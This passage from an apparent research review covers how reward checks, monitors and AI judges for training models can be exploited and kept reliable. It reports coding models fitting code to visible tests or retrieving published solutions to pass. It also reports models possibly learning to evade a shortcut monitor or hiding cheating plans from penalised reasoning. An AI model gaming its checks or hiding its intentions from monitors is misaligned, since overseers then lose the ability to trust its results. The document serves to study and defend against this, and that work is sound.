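*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) reports that an earlier version of the method cut a stronger attacker's success rate from 39.2 to 16.7 percent. The paper acknowledges that the loop can repair only what its own attacker finds. As Rajan's audit showed, a success rate depends on the attacker as well as the check, so an owner should treat it as a lower limit on what a better attacker could achieve. Zeng and colleagues leave the effect on training for future work, so the attack rate has not yet been shown to predict how a model will behave when nobody tells it to cheat.

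### Checks that have to change

A repaired check may still become outdated as the model learns. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team argues that no fixed reward can stay effective as a model becomes more capable, and that checks have to develop along with the models they judge.

This is too strong as a general rule. Freivalds' test has the same bound on false accepts against any decider that doesn't know the test's coin flips. Rice's theorem, which the team cites, implies that no algorithm can correctly decide every program's behavior, but a check can still avoid all false accepts by rejecting some good programs, as the rule against loops does. The argument applies better to the test suites and AI judges the team was using.

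Before training a coding model, the team removed later fixes from the projects' records and turned off network access for tasks that didn't need it. An automated reviewer then classified what the model did in each run. About 60 percent of all runs passed their tests. The model fitted its code to the visible tests in 30 percent of runs, and 52 percent of those passed. It retrieved a published solution in 4 percent of runs, and 72 percent of those passed.

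Training reinforces whatever passes, so the rarer behavior was more worrying. This comparison resembles the conditional advantage that Egashira and colleagues calculated, but it doesn't need an exact check, so an ordinary owner could make it. It shows only a correlation, since models might, for example, use the visible tests mainly when a task is hard. The team used the comparison to decide what to monitor, not to forecast which behaviors would spread.

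During training, a monitor examined the model's commands, network access and edits, and the team reduced the reward when the monitor found a suspicious pattern. After each stage, an AI reviewer searched recent runs for new shortcuts and added any it found to the monitor's list. The table shows averages over three versions of SWE-bench.

| | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without a detected shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
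| Passed with a detected shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Total passed | 68.8% | 61.1% |

An owner who looked only at the total would have preferred the model trained without the monitor. But the monitor used in training also produced these counts. A pass that relied on a shortcut not on the list would appear in the table as honest, so part of the improvement could come from the model getting better at avoiding detection.

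The monitor checked the model's actions, not its written reasoning. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025) that penalizing the written reasoning can backfire, because a model can learn to leave its plans to cheat out of the reasoning and still cheat.

Keeping a check up to date takes a lot of work because somebody has to review new output for as long as training continues. A rating from before training also has to be renewed.

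### The trap in measuring current output

An owner can renew a check's rating by measuring the check on the decider's current output. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) shows how this can mislead the owner when the check covers only one part of the task.

Suppose an answer to a math problem is right only if it has the required format and the correct number. A format check scores each answer. The owner knows only which answers are right overall, and measures how well the format scores separate right answers from wrong ones.

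A common measure of this is the AUC, or area under the ROC curve. It is the probability that a randomly drawn right answer scores higher than a randomly drawn wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Perfect separation gives 1, and random scoring gives 0.5.

Let q be the share of wrong answers that have a good format and are wrong only because of the number. The wrong answer in a random pair can then be one of two things:

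- With probability 1 − q, it has a bad format. Let A_own be the probability that the check ranks the right answer above it.
- With probability q, it has a good format but the wrong number. Let A_cross be the probability that the check ranks the right answer above it.

Adding the two cases gives

AUC = (1 − q) · A_own + q · A_cross

A perfect format check always ranks a right answer above a badly formatted one, so A_own is 1. It gives all well-formatted answers the same score, so every pair of the second kind is a tie and A_cross is 1/2. Its AUC is therefore 1 − q/2.

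As a model learns the format, most of its remaining mistakes are wrong numbers, so q, the share of wrong answers with a good format, rises. In an experiment on grade-school mathematics, training raised the share of right answers from 30 to 65 percent and raised q from 16 to 96 percent. At separating right answers from wrong ones, the score of a perfect format check would have fallen from 0.92 to 0.52, where 0.5 is a coin flip. The actual format check's score fell from 0.92 to 0.51, although it still ranked right answers above badly formatted ones more than 99 percent of the time.

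The measurement can even give a worse check a higher score. In an engine-design task, a design had to be feasible and meet a mass target. When 97 percent of the failed designs were feasible, a perfect feasibility check scored 0.515, while an imperfect one scored 0.532. The imperfect check made some mistakes about feasibility, but its scores also carried a little information about mass. It scores higher than the perfect check when more than 64 percent of the failed designs are feasible.

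A low AUC doesn't rule out a real problem either. In another experiment, an optimizer found designs that the check rated almost certain to be feasible, but only 1.8 percent of them were. Cieślak and Łubiński found the same low AUC there, so an owner can't tell from the AUC alone whether the decider has improved or is exploiting the check.

The owner falls into the trap by retraining the check on current output. The researchers tested this with programs that process heart signals and had to stay within time and memory limits. A small check judged whether each program met the limits. They retrained the check in three ways, then measured its AUC for that judgment alone on output from before the language model's training. The table gives results for two types of check, a neural network and a set of decision trees.

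| Data used to retrain the check | Programs by Llama | Programs by Phi |
|---|---|---|
| None (original check) | 1.000, 1.000 | 1.000, 1.000 |
| Current programs, labeled by overall success | 0.883, 0.567 | 0.908, 0.519 |
| Current programs, labeled by whether they met the limits | 0.999, 0.765 | 0.994, 1.000 |
| The same, plus an equal number of older programs | 1.000, 1.000 | 1.000, 1.000 |

Labeling by overall success trained the checks to predict something other than violations of the limits. When the researchers used these damaged checks to help choose the best of 16 programs, violations rose by 1 to 6 percentage points. The right labels avoided most of the damage. Some remained because the improved models rarely broke the limits, so the current programs contained few examples of violations.

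Adding older programs, with their failures, prevented the damage. An owner should therefore keep an archive of known failures, test each part of a check on the failures it is meant to catch, and include the archived failures whenever they retrain the check. Keeping the archive takes less work than finding new examples. If 97 percent of current failures have a different cause, the owner has to diagnose about 1,000 of them to find 30 relevant ones.

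Five of the study's six registered predictions held. The sixth, that retraining would reliably raise the AUC on current output, failed. Cieślak and Łubiński used small checks for limits that a computer can measure exactly, and did not retrain a check the size of a language model. An archive contains only old kinds of failure, so it preserves what a check could already do but may not help against a new trick.

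### Checks the decider never trained against

An owner can also keep some checks out of training and use them only to see whether an apparent improvement is real. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 checks for robots, proposes this when checks supply a training reward.

How accurate a check must be depends on its use. Someone choosing among recordings made without the check in mind can accept an average error rate. According to Wan and colleagues, a check that supplies a reward, or decides in real time whether a robot may act, must have no exploitable region, because the robot's training or planning will search for one.

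Even two ordinary uses can favor different checks. When the Qwen team compared AI models as evaluators of whole programs, Qwen 3.7 Plus picked the best of several programs 67 percent of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro 55 percent. But the programs that DeepSeek rated good enough to keep averaged 0.611 on their tests, slightly higher than the 0.595 for those Qwen kept.

To find out how much of a gain is real, the owner scores the first and last versions of the decider twice, once with the training check and once with a panel of checks that played no part in training. The proposed measure is

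share of the gain that transfers = gain according to the panel / gain according to the training check

If the training check's average rises from 50 to 70 and the panel's from 50 to 55, the share is 5/20, or 0.25. A negative share means the panel rated the decider worse than before. The share is unreliable when the training check shows little gain, so the survey recommends reporting both gains as well. The two scales also have to be comparable, since a panel that uses a narrower range of scores would make a real gain look partly fake.

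This method requires extra verdicts only for the versions the owner wants to compare. It works only after the decider has trained for a while, though an owner could still stop a run early. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) applies the idea to language models by scoring answers every 20 training steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another family. It tracks how many criteria the training judge credits but the stronger one rejects.

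A panel can confirm a gain as well as expose a false one. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), two outside judges scored systems that search for documents and write an answer. With three documents, a system trained on rubrics averaged 0.755 and one trained only on search results averaged 0.743. The paper treats steady disagreement between the judges as evidence that they worked independently, but judges who regularly disagree can still share blind spots.

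Wan and colleagues also want researchers to search for wrong answers that a check accepts and to compare the check's error rates before and after training. They found that no one in robotics had yet run such a search against a learned check. Mahmoud and colleagues treat their panel as a stronger reference, not as ground truth. Surprise re-measurement worked on polluters in Gujarat because engineers measured the pollution itself, whereas an additional AI judge only adds another opinion.

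### How many independent votes a panel has

The value of these opinions depends on how often the judges make the same mistakes. If k judges have an average correlation of φ between their errors, the panel is worth roughly

k / (1 + (k − 1) · φ)

independent votes. With no correlation, nine judges are worth nine votes, and with perfect correlation they are worth one. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 among nine language models, which makes them worth 9 / (1 + 8 · 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions. If their errors had been independent, this should have happened less than once.

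Using the best models from several companies doesn't make their errors independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), leading models were more accurate than open ones on a standard test of judges, but their remaining errors were more strongly correlated. The correlation was about the same between judges from different companies (0.42) as between different Gemini models (0.40). Six leading judges were worth only 1.9 independent votes. Adding five open models raised this to 3.8, because the two groups shared fewer errors. An owner may therefore gain more by adding a somewhat weaker judge that makes different mistakes than by adding another leading one.

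Both studies measured correlations on fixed sets of questions. Training could make the problem worse by leading a model to exploit a flaw that its training judge shares with the panel, so that the panel would confirm a false gain. The models in the experiment by Liu and colleagues came to fool the "gold" judge in much the same way.

A panel also stops being independent if its verdicts influence which model is kept. A developer who trains 50 versions and releases the one the panel likes best has selected for the panel's errors, even if no version was trained on the panel's scores. To find out how good the chosen version is, the developer needs another check that wasn't used to choose it.
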